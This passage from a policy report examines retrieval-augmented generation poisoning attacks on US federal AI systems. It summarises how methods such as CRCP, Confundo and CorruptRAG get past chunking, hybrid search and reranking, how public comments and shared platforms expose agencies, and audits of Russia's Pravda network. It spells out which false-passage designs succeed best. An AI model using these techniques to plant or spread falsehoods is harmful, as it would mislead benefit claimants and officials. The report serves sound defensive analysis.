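They tested three published attacks and their own, called CRCP, which they designed to survive chunking and reranking. With chunks of 128 characters, the median results were:

| Attack | Signal retention |
|---|---|
| Joint-GCG | 0.30 |
| PoisonedRAG | 0.32 |
| RAG Paradox | 0.34 |
| CRCP | 0.81 |

By their estimate, a chunk needs about 0.70 for a reranker to reliably select it. All documents from the three older attacks fell below that level, compared with 7 per cent of CRCP's.

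A chunk of 128 characters is only about 20 words, much shorter than the few paragraphs a policy assistant might store. At 512 characters, the older attacks' medians were about 0.39 higher, which puts them close to the 0.70 threshold. Chunking should therefore give much less protection to an agency that uses long chunks. The PoisonedRAG figure is surprisingly low, given that the attack puts the target question in the planted text. A short question would fit within 128 characters, and the chunk containing it should match well.

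CRCP gets around chunking by making each part of the document self-contained. In the waiver memo, every paragraph would mention overpayment waivers and state the ten-day deadline. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, instead trained a small language model to write much shorter planted passages, about 30 words each. During training, they cut each passage at a random point and rewarded the model according to whichever half worked better. One of the resulting passages used three short sentences to say that Slytherin had the Quaffle, a ball in a Harry Potter game.

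The test system used chunks of 128 tokens, about 500 characters, and gave the model the three best matches. With one planted text per question, Confundo succeeded on 88 per cent of the Harry Potter questions when Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters wrote the answers. AuthChain, the best of four older attacks, succeeded on 54 per cent. Without the training for document processing, Confundo's success rate fell to 59 per cent. Larger chunks helped some of the older attacks but slightly weakened Confundo, because they surrounded its short claim with more unrelated text.

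### Matching a question in the user's own words

A text tailored to one exact question may fail when a user words the question differently. Hu, Jiang and colleagues found that rewording the questions cut the older attacks' success by a further 40 to 50 per cent, but Confundo's by only 7 per cent. They had trained Confundo on several versions of each question. Zou and colleagues saw smaller losses when they reworded questions, perhaps because they planted five texts for each question and the system stored those texts whole.

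Some attacks also depend on knowing which embedding model the target uses. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested this on 156,777 documents from a network security vendor. Planted documents tuned for a different collection and embedding model did not appear in the search results in any of the three scenarios. Documents tuned with the vendor's embedding model ranked first or second in all three. Three scenarios are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that a document tuned for one agency's system may not work in another's.

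An ordinary false passage can reach the top results without this kind of tuning. In *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026), a language model wrote passages of 80 to 120 words that stated a wrong answer in the style of an encyclopaedia. About 61.5 per cent of these untuned passages reached the top ten results in a store of 2.68 million passages.

### Adding keyword search

Keyword search scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words. Mixed search, also called hybrid search, combines this score with the embedding score. Thornton used a weighted average:

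score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × keyword score

Both scores are first rescaled to between 0 and 1, and α sets the weight of the embedding score. Mixed search could stop an attacker who has reworded a document to bring its embedding close to the question's, because the document may still lack the question's words.

Thornton tested 50 such attacks on 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Each attack used two documents, one linking harmless security topics to the attacker's subject and the other containing the harmful instructions. With embedding search alone, both documents reached the top five in 38 per cent of the attacks. Adding keyword search reduced this to zero at all three weights tested.

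Thornton then tuned 25 attacks to both kinds of search and reported success rates of 20 to 44 per cent, depending on the weight. That range includes the original 38 per cent, so the lasting benefit of mixed search is uncertain. But the 38 per cent is the share of attacks in which both documents appeared, while the later rates include only attacks in which the documents also stayed out of the results for most harmless queries. The table separates the two measures.

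| Attack and search method | Both documents retrieved | Retrieved and stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to embeddings, embedding search alone | 38% | 6% |
| Tuned to embeddings, mixed search | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned to both, mixed search | 100% | 20–44% |

On both measures, attackers who adapted to mixed search did better than the original attackers did against embedding search alone. But Thornton ran the last test on a sample of only 2,000 documents, where the planted ones had much less competition, so the result doesn't prove that keyword search helps attackers. That test also didn't include embedding search alone, so it can't show how much protection keyword search still gave.

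Thornton recommends giving keyword search at least half the weight, but this helps an attacker who knows that the system uses keywords. The adapted attack succeeded least often, at 20 per cent, when keyword search had 30 per cent of the weight, and most often, at 44 per cent, when it had 70 per cent.

Mixed search also failed to keep planted documents out of the top results when the collection was a sample of Wikipedia articles. In all 25 attacks, both planted documents reached the top five with or without keyword search. Thornton counted these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for harmless queries. But an attacker spreading a false waiver deadline might not mind if the memo also appeared for other benefits questions.

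Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, found that a far cruder document, which repeated the target question and then continued with other text, could get through mixed search. One such document per question reached the top ten results for all 300 questions about scientific claims and for 88.9 per cent of 323 questions in a medical collection.

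The attacker didn't need the full question. For long scientific questions, planting five documents containing two randomly chosen words from the question put at least one of them in the top ten 39.5 per cent of the time. With four words, this rose to 89.5 per cent. Sung and colleagues used collections of only 5,183 and 3,633 documents, and their mixed search used an older method of measuring meaning. They also didn't test whether a language model would base its answers on the planted text.

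Thornton also tried adding keywords, up to 15 per cent of a document, and all 25 versions failed. The results may differ because Thornton needed two documents to appear together and Sung's documents covered much more of the question. Any plausible memo about the deadline for an overpayment waiver will contain the words "overpayment", "waiver" and probably "deadline", so it may match the keyword search without added keywords.

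### Reranking

A reranker, unlike an embedding model, processes the question and the chunk together, so it can better judge whether the chunk answers the question. Text that an attacker has tuned only to have an embedding similar to the question's may therefore rank high in the first search but low after reranking.

Nie and colleagues compared a simple system with one that added chunking and reranking. The ranges below cover three question sets and six language models.

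| Attack | Simple system | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP | 90–96% | 89–96% |

The three older attacks lost most of their effect, while CRCP lost almost none. With 128-character chunks, CRCP succeeded 80 to 86 per cent of the time when the software embedded each chunk separately, and 70 to 77 per cent with late chunking, where the software processes the whole document before dividing it. The surrounding text then affects each chunk's embedding, which weakens a claim concentrated in one place.

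The scoring makes some of these attacks look more damaging than they were. When the simple system was under the PoisonedRAG attack, 32.6 per cent of GPT-4o's replies to Natural Questions counted as correct and 88.2 per cent counted as successful attacks, so at least a fifth must have counted as both. A claims representative who saw both the correct deadline and the false one in a reply would have a reason to check.

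Planning for the reranker makes CRCP much more effective. With GPT-4o, the full version succeeded 92.2 per cent of the time, compared with 14.2 per cent for a version tuned only for embedding search. Nie and colleagues tuned their documents on openly available models of a similar design, so an attacker doesn't need access to the agency's own reranker.

Reranking made much less difference in the Confundo experiments. Confundo's success rate fell from 88 to 78 per cent, and AuthChain's stayed at about 55 per cent. This is probably because the reranker only reordered chunks already chosen for the model, so the model still received the poisoned ones. The reranker in Nie's system passed on only some of the chunks it was given.

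Combining several defences helps more. Qian's own attack, which produces fluent text, succeeded against the model on 57.5 per cent of questions in the Natural Questions dataset. Combining defences in the search and answering stages cut this to 25.6 per cent, but the system took six times as long to respond.

### What the model does with the text

Once a false chunk reaches the model, the result depends partly on how the system uses it. Korn compared four system designs on 921 questions from Natural Questions, with one planted document per question. All four used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, so the model didn't cause the differences between their results.

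In the basic design, the model searched once and answered from ten passages. In the agent design, it could search repeatedly and open individual documents. In the debate design, ten copies of the model each received one passage and discussed their answers, and another copy used the discussion to decide. In the recursive design, the model wrote code to inspect and compare about 2,600 passages per question.

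Korn tested each design with a plain false passage and with CorruptRAG, whose text says that sources giving the correct answer are out of date. The attack columns below cover only questions that the design answered correctly without poison. For the plain passage, they also exclude questions where the planted text never reached the system.

| Design | Accuracy without poison | CorruptRAG succeeded | Plain false passage succeeded |
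|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 92.0% | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% |

The agent offers the most practical improvement. Its median response time was 11.0 seconds, against 6.4 for the basic design and 79.5 for the recursive one. Korn can't say how much of the recursive design's resistance came from its method rather than from having more genuine passages. The debate design looks less useful because it gave no definite answer to 41.4 per cent of questions even without poison. However, Korn's version differed from the original and may have performed worse.

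The agent could still be swayed by persuasive wording, even though it searched more. Under CorruptRAG, 63 per cent of its wrong answers repeated phrases from the attack, such as "outdated" or "latest data", compared with 34 per cent for the basic design. In the basic design, CorruptRAG's success rate across all questions was 50 percentage points higher than the plain passage's. Korn attributes about 32 points of that gap to the wording and 18 to more reliable retrieval.

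Questions with short factual answers tended to be vulnerable in all four designs, while questions with longer answers in several parts were more resistant. A waiver deadline is a short factual answer, and GPT-5-mini is less likely to have learned it in training than the answers to Natural Questions.

The attack's success also depends on the model. Thornton gave five models the poisoned documents in 15 scenarios, and the success rate ranged from 46.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 to 93.3 per cent for Meta's Llama 4. However, the documents contained instructions for tasks such as bypassing a login system, which safety training may teach a model to refuse, whereas a model has no such reason to refuse to repeat a deadline.

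### Why plain false passages may get through

Chunking, mixed search and reranking can defeat attacks that weren't designed to get past them, especially those that rely on text tuned to one embedding model. They offer much less protection against a short, clear, false passage. If the waiver memo's subject and deadline are in the same sentence, that sentence will probably stay in one chunk. The sentence also shares important words with the question and answers it directly, so the keyword search and the reranker are both likely to rank it high.

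In Korn's results for the basic design, the search retrieved this kind of passage about 61.5 per cent of the time, and the passage succeeded in 52.1 per cent of those cases, counting all questions. Multiplying the two gives about 32 per cent, close to the 32.8 per cent that Korn measured overall. The system therefore gave the false answer to nearly a third of the questions without any tuning by the attacker.

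Korn's system had neither keyword search nor a reranker, so the results don't show how often a plain passage would get through both. The high success rates of CRCP and Confundo suggest that clear, self-contained text can survive a fuller pipeline, but both methods also tune that text for the attack. These were all laboratory systems, and an agency's documents, chunk sizes and search settings could produce quite different results.

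An agency could use a private copy of its knowledge base to measure how much of an attack survives. Hu, Jiang and colleagues warn that testing only with older attacks can create a false sense of security, because those attacks fail for reasons that a better-prepared attacker can avoid. A more useful test would include plain false memos, a genuine memo with only the deadline changed, and questions worded the way staff ask them.

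## Why public submissions and shared platforms expose federal systems

In most of the retrieval experiments, the researchers put the poisoned text into the knowledge base themselves. A real attacker has to get it there, and a private company can make that difficult by refusing text from strangers, but federal agencies often can't. They take comments on proposed rules, complaints, applications for grants and benefits, and records requests from anyone who writes in. These submissions can poison an AI system only if they reach it, so the exposure depends on how often a language model processes or searches them.

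### How many systems agencies have

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 282 uses of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 in 2023 (*Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, 2025). More than half of these uses were still at the idea, purchase or development stage.

The White House Office of Management and Budget's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, covering AI of every kind. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105 per cent increase from 1,757 in 2024. The trade outlet FedScoop reports an increase of nearly 70 per cent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100, presumably from a later and fuller count. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses were deployed or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use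 cases in the US federal government* (2026). The inventory excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

None of these totals measures how many systems read text from outsiders. Agencies put 61 per cent of the generative uses that GAO counted in a category for internal support. That category describes what a tool is for, so it can include tools that read text written by outsiders. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services used it for at least two tools that read public comments.

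### What outsiders send

Agencies have connected AI tools to several of these channels or plan to. Steven Bradbury, the deputy secretary of transportation, said in July 2026 that his department uses AI to speed up rulemaking, where a complicated rule can attract tens of thousands of comments. He also expects AI to help review hundreds of grant applications, according to Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives* (2026). The other examples in the table come from the Department of Labor's *AI Use Case Inventory*, FedScoop's account of the health department's inventory, and HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*.

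| What outsiders send | What the tool does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on health rules | Judges which side each comment takes | In testing when HHS filed the entry |
| Feedback to the Labor Department | Scores how likely staff are to be able to act on each comment | Deployed |
| Forms for continuing benefits | Extracts set fields and flags cases for a person to review | Deployed |
| Requests for records | Helps prepare responses | Not yet deployed |
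| Grant applications | Helps reviewers choose projects | Expected |

These tools give outsiders different amounts of influence. A claimant has little room to plant a false statement in a form if the software extracts only a few set fields. A grant applicant writes pages of prose and has an obvious financial motive to hide an instruction to the model in them. An application normally affects only the decision about that applicant, but comments are summarized together, so one person's text can change the summary of everyone's comments.

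Staff at Labor use the scoring tool to decide which comments to review first, so a planted comment could matter even if it contains nothing false. Someone who learns which wording scores well could push a set of comments to the front, and a genuine complaint with a low score might wait a long time for review.

Other agency tools search for outside text themselves. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is piloting OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report from what it finds. An internal study found that 94 per cent of prompts produced successful, high-quality reports, according to FedScoop. That figure is a useful measure of the tool's ordinary performance, but a report can be well written and correctly cited even if one of its sources was planted. GAO describes another health department project that extracts information from publications to find polio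 outbreaks in places that experts thought were free of the disease. Health workers would probably soon disprove a false report of an outbreak there by going to check.

### The 2017 comment docket

The main precedent for automated submissions predates these tools. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net-neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The proceeding drew more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press, 2021). The details below also draw on Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

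| Origin | Fake comments | Position | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign that the broadband industry funded | More than 8.5 million | For repeal | Marketing companies used real people's names without consent |
| A 19-year-old student | More than 7.7 million | Against repeal | Automated software and fake names |
| Unknown | More than 1.6 million | Against repeal | Fake names, many with addresses outside the United States |

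The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 49 cents a comment. Its organisers had hired the marketing companies to recruit real supporters, and the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. One marketing company copied its names from a stolen database posted online. Some of the marketing companies had also sent more than a million comments and messages to other federal rulemakings and to federal and state officials.

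The fake comments were meant to impress people, so this was not data poisoning. Internal documents showed that the industry campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. But the case is good evidence that outsiders can get false text into an agency's records. Zou and colleagues needed only five planted texts per targeted question to change most of a retrieval system's answers. An intake process that accepted 18 million fake comments would be unlikely to stop five planted texts.

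The problem may have eased since then. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary* of a discussion about AI in rulemaking reports that Regulations.gov, the site most agencies use for comments, has not had the same trouble since 2017, and that the FCC has changed some of its procedures. Some rules still attract large mass mailings, though none approaches the FCC's total. This is reassuring about floods of comments, but much less so about small numbers of planted comments, which would not noticeably change the volume.

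### Sorting comments with a language model

One of the better-documented federal cases concerns Head Start, the preschool programme for poor families. HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule* describes a language model that tagged parts of each comment by topic, sentiment and intent, then drafted a summary for each topic. Specialists from the Head Start office read the comments topic by topic and refined the drafts. HHS retired the tool in February 2024.

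The CDC built its newer stance tool to work on future rules without retraining. Lee (2026) reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that by August 2026 the CDC was using a tool of this kind and the Department of Transportation was using AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. The Environmental Protection Agency has said it may use AI to help read and respond to comments, according to E&E News' *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*.

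In 2017, the FCC received about 9.3 million fake comments opposing the repeal of net neutrality rules and 8.5 million supporting it. A tool that classifies comments by stance could have labelled every one correctly and reported a split of 52 to 48 per cent to the commissioners, but that result would have been meaningless because the comments were fake. Accuracy tests on individual comments would not reveal this problem.

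The number of supporters doesn't decide a rulemaking. Ascher (2026), a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, explains in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that agencies must respond adequately to significant comments, and that a court can strike down a rule if they don't. An opponent of a rule could try to exploit this by submitting many versions of one complaint. If a tool drafts a topic summary from 200 comments, and 150 of them are reworded versions of that complaint, the draft might omit a serious objection that appears in a single comment. If staff then fail to answer that objection, the opponent has grounds to sue.

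A planted falsehood is a smaller problem in a summary of public comments than in a benefits assistant, provided the summary attributes it. The sentence "One commenter claims that the agency's study found no benefit" is true even if the study doesn't exist. It becomes dangerous if another tool later retrieves it and drops the words "one commenter claims".

Ascher argues that agencies should not use a language model where checking its work takes as much effort as doing the work, and doubts whether comment review passes this test. The surest way to find what a summary left out is to read the comments. CDC staff reviewed all the responses by hand after using an earlier topic-sorting tool, according to HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling*. This protects well against both mistakes and attacks, but it saves much less labour.

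Ascher suggests two checks that take less work. An agency could run the tool on past rulemakings and compare its summaries with the agency's own analysis, or check whether a new summary includes a sample of comments that staff independently judged significant. Past rulemakings are a good test for ordinary errors but a poor one for poisoning, because nobody wrote those comments to mislead a language model. The second check is better because it uses current comments, although staff would have to find the significant ones without the tool.

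### Predictable questions and trusted answers

Most of the retrieval attacks described earlier require the attacker to choose a question in advance. This is easy in government, where rules such as those on overpayment waivers are public, forms have fixed names and numbers, and claimants ask much the same things every week. An attacker can write a false memo for the question "How long do I have to request a waiver?" with reasonable confidence that a claims representative will soon type something like it.

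Rulemaking is even more predictable, because the agency publishes the proposed rule and the comment deadline. A commenter has weeks to submit, without the precise timing needed to get an edit into a Wikipedia dump, and the comment stays in the record.

The law also requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, so an outsider can often find out which office uses a model to read what the public sends it. The entry for the CDC's stance tool also explains the method. These inventories save an attacker some work, but they let the public question how agencies use AI. Hiding them would probably not stop a determined attacker, who could guess that a large agency uses some tool to sort comments.

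A false answer does more damage when people treat it as official. A woman who gets the wrong waiver deadline from a search engine may look for a second source, but if a claims representative gives it to her, she will probably believe it and may never file. The representative may also trust the AI system too much. Ascher warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's confidently worded output. Defense Department and NASA officials told GAO that users can feel falsely certain about what these systems produce.

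### One platform, many offices

Agencies increasingly use AI models through shared platforms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government, runs a platform called USAi that offers chat, code generation and document summaries. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year, according to MeriTalk. The military's platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 and had 1.7 million users by the following September, in a workforce of about 3 million (Fortune, 2026).

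Sharing a model changes how the risk is spread. Suppose 25 agencies each use a different model, and an attacker has a 4 per cent chance of corrupting any one of them. If the attacker tries all 25, one agency is affected on average:

25 × 0.04 = 1

If all 25 agencies share one model with the same 4 per cent chance of being corrupted, the average number affected is still one, but usually none are affected, and 4 per cent of the time all 25 are. The attacker also has to corrupt only one model instead of 25. These numbers are invented, and the comparison assumes that the shared model is no harder to corrupt than a separate one. A central team might test a model more thoroughly than 25 small offices could, and it can withdraw a bad one for every agency on the same day.

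How far poison spreads also depends on what agencies share. USAi gives many agencies access to the same models, so a backdoor from one model's pretraining could reach all the agencies that use that model, while a false memo in one agency's own document store would stay within that agency.

GenAI.mil has more routes for bad text because it can answer from web searches and documents that users supply. Users had uploaded more than 6.9 million documents by May 2026, according to CDO Magazine (2026), some of which presumably came from contractors or other outsiders. If the platform keeps uploads private, a poisoned file misleads only the user who added it. But the military has also moved its policy search tool, GAMECHANGER, into GenAI.mil, according to its AI office, the CDAO. An altered instruction in that collection could mislead anyone who asks about the subject.

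The platform offers special versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, so users can get "a first, second and third opinion", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Comparing answers is a sensible check on a fault in one model, but it does little against a planted document, because all three models may repeat the document's claims if the user gives them the same file.

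A foreign state would have good reason to attempt this. A false answer that steers a procurement officer away from a reliable supplier, or misstates the terms of an agreement with an ally, could be worth far more than it costs to publish. The state would need a page that GenAI.mil's web search returns, but wouldn't have to break into the platform. A government that already runs networks of propaganda sites could easily publish such a page.

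That argument rests on motive, and the 2017 docket adds little evidence for it. Many of the 1.6 million comments of unknown origin gave foreign addresses, but a commenter anywhere could have entered one.

### Three systems compared

The Labor Department's inventory includes two contrasting retrieval tools. DAISI, which staff already use, finds and summarises information from internal sources. The other, which is not yet deployed, uses RAG to summarise evaluation reports and public comments for the Bureau of International Labor Affairs. The table compares both with GenAI.mil when a user turns on its web search. The inventory doesn't cover how staff check the answers, so the last row is a judgement about what would probably happen.

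| | DAISI | International labor tool | GenAI.mil with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to it | Department staff and anyone using their accounts | Report authors and members of the public who comment | Anyone who can publish a web page |
| Who relies on the answer | Department staff | Bureau staff, and people affected by their decisions | Up to 1.7 million military and civilian users |
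| How an error might be noticed | A colleague knows the policy, or the office that wrote it checks the original | Someone reads the comments, or a commenter complains of being left out | A user checks the cited page against an official source |

DAISI has the fewest possible attackers and the best chance of correction, because someone in the building probably wrote the document. GenAI.mil has the most possible attackers and the most users, but they ask about so many subjects that a single planted page would affect few of them. An error about an obscure subject might come up in only a few conversations, with no one able to see the pattern.

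The international labor tool has a much smaller audience, but its errors could be the hardest to catch. Staff would use it to avoid reading a large number of documents, yet reading them is the main way to discover that the summary is wrong. Source links help staff check a planted claim that appears in the answer, but don't reveal a genuine comment that the answer omits.

### The case for keeping intake open

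Many agency assistants don't have this exposure, so the 3,611 federal uses of AI shouldn't all be treated as open to the public. SSA's policy chatbot and the health department's assistant for personnel questions both search agency documents, and the National Institutes of Health is preparing a similar tool for staff questions about ethics policies. Letters from the public shouldn't affect any of them unless someone adds the letters to the knowledge base. Insiders and forged documents are still risks, but accepting public submissions doesn't make either much worse.

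When a system reads public text, an agency would usually lose more than it gained by refusing public submissions. Agencies have to consider public comments when they write regulations, and the comments sometimes contain facts that officials don't have. For example, a small clinic may be the only commenter that knows a proposed form can't record a common treatment. If an agency accepted comments only from organisations it already knew, it would lose that information and some of the public's trust in the rule.

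Milder restrictions also have drawbacks. Checking names against real people would have missed many of the fake comments from 2017, because the marketing companies used real names. Requiring a verified account would stop more of them, but it would also deter people who lack identity documents or fear their employer. An agency could reject comments that look machine-written, but it would also reject comments from people who used a chatbot to improve their English. The attorney general recommended technical safeguards against unauthorised bulk submissions, Axios reported. These seem worthwhile for limiting mass submissions, but almost useless for stopping someone who submits five carefully written comments.

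The stronger argument for openness applies to what agencies receive, but not to everything their AI systems search. An agency's duty to accept letters about overpayment waivers doesn't require it to add them to the store that its benefits assistant uses to explain the rules. Agencies could keep public submissions in a separate store and label each chunk as a claim from a member of the public. This would take little effort and remove the easiest way for a stranger's letter to influence an official answer.

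Separation can't protect a tool that summarises public comments. The agency can limit the damage by grouping near-identical comments and giving the model one copy with a count, so that a mass mailing doesn't crowd out other comments. Staff could then spend their time reading the unique comments, where a serious objection from one clinic is most likely to appear. A well-written fake would also be in that group, so a person would have to decide whether to believe it.

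## Attempts observed outside the laboratory

The best-documented attempt to plant text for AI systems on the open web is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Claims about its success rest on four grades of evidence:

| Grade | What someone has to show |
|---|---|
| Placement | The text is where an AI system will read it |
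| Citation | A system links to the text in an answer |
| Changed answer | The answer would have been different without the text |
| Harm | Someone relied on the changed answer and lost by it |

Researchers have shown fairly clearly that Pravda planted text and that AI systems cited it. Showing that the text changed an answer is much harder, because it requires comparing the same system's answers with and without the text.

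### A network with few human readers

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the Pravda network in February 2024 and traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, concluded that the articles were probably meant for machines to read, and named the practice "large language model (LLM) grooming".

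This is reasonable evidence of intent, but a contractor might also publish millions of unread articles to impress a client with large numbers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard, which rates news sites for reliability, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that Pravda had spread. Its staff put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request meant to produce misinformation. Alyukov and colleagues, writing in a Harvard Kennedy School journal, tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 about seven weeks after NewsGuard published. They took 5 of their 13 questions from NewsGuard's report and entered every question four times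 per chatbot, in both Manchester and Bern.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that linked to Pravda | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |
| Answers that repeated or supported the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |

The two teams found Pravda links at fairly similar rates. The much larger gap in the last row probably comes mostly from differences in the questions and the scoring. NewsGuard asked the chatbots "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten repeated the false claim that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and requested a yes or no. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard published neither its full list of questions nor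 its coding scheme.

A later NewsGuard audit suggests that the wording of a prompt matters a lot. Blachez (2026), in *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, tested the free chatbot of the French company Mistral on ten false claims about the war in Iran. In English, it repeated 1 of the 10 after a neutral question, 6 after a leading one and 8 after a request for misinformation. The headline rate of 50 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what someone who asks a neutral question will see. But a claims representative who has heard a rumour might well ask a leading question, such as why the waiver deadline changed to ten days.

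Neither of the 2025 audits shows that Pravda caused most of the false answers. About 151 of the 450 chatbot answers in NewsGuard's audit repeated a false claim, but only 56 of the 450 linked to one of the network's false stories, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. In the other audit, 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim didn't rely on Pravda links. In these cases, the chatbots may have found the claim on another site, learned it in training, or accepted the question's premise.

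The rate also varied widely between products, around the 8 per cent average. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, more than a quarter of all its answers, while ChatGPT and Gemini gave none. The average is therefore of limited use to an agency buying a particular product.

The links themselves almost certainly came from live search, since some of the cited articles were only weeks old. Both audits are therefore good evidence that search-connected chatbots cited the articles, but they provide very little evidence about training data.

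### Deliberate seeding or a lack of better sources

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for an obscure claim finds Pravda because few other sources cover it. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. None of the links came from the three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. NewsGuard's questions produced 14 links, and five questions that closely matched obscure Pravda stories produced 20.

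This pattern is weak evidence against seeding, because even a deliberate campaign would succeed first on subjects with few genuine pages. Inventing an event creates such a void, since newspapers don't report that an event didn't happen. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, since it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. However, a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids even if it doesn't target them.

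The data-void explanation is better at explaining how the false text reaches the answer than at showing that nobody intended it to. It also suggests the risk is limited, because most people ask about well-covered subjects, and the chatbots in this study never cited Pravda on those.

Answers look much worse when researchers ask only about data voids. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index commissioned tests of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large with live search. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims and repeated the claim in about 70 per cent of them, though many of those answers included a warning or a rebuttal. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it (roughly 20 per cent of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48 per cent (roughly 34 per cent of all its answers).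 The answers also varied between attempts. Asked eight times whether Russia had taken a certain Ukrainian village, Mistral sometimes replied that there was no evidence and sometimes stated the capture as fact.

GDI also tested whether search results changed Claude's answers by blocking 191 sites from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 out of 34. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, but the result fits NewsGuard's warning that blocking Pravda leaves the original sources of its stories in place.

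### Open state media in the Latvian election

A much larger study of live search, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), found that neither grooming nor data voids explained most citations of Russian sources. The report, written for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. According to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), the researchers put 54 questions in three languages to Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews over ten weeks.

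| Language of the question | Cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences | Cited a source that a hostile state owns |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

Only 44 of 4,531 hostile citations, about 1 per cent, led to Pravda, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. The chatbots more often cited Russia's foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and other long-established Russian-language sites. These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so a lack of coverage can't explain the citations. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame how the systems choose sources in Russian.

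bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на* (2026) reported that the centre's director, Jānis Sārts, had suggested a different explanation two months earlier, in September. He told a magazine that deliberate poisoning was the most likely cause, partly because a test in another country had not produced similar results. The final study compared Latvia with Sweden, where 20.9 per cent of Russian-language answers cited hostile sources. It also found no increase before the Latvian vote. The lack of an increase is evidence against a late campaign aimed at the election, but not against one that had been running steadily for years.

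Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found the answers generally factual, so a citation does not by itself make an answer false. Citation rates depend heavily on which outlets researchers count. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, reported state-aligned propaganda in 57 per cent of answers to about 180 questions on three conflicts. The most-cited sources in its study included Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency as well as Pravda, so the figure can't be compared with Latvia's.

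### Traces in training data

Evidence about Pravda's effect through training is much thinner. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, reported that Wikipedia contributors were using Pravda sites as sources. This gives the network a route into training data, since most developers use Wikipedia for training. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab reported finding 37 of the network's English-language articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The network had made copying easy by publishing a directory of its pages for crawlers. Even so, 40,000 pages are only about 0.002 per cent of the roughly 2 billion in a single monthly Common Crawl release.

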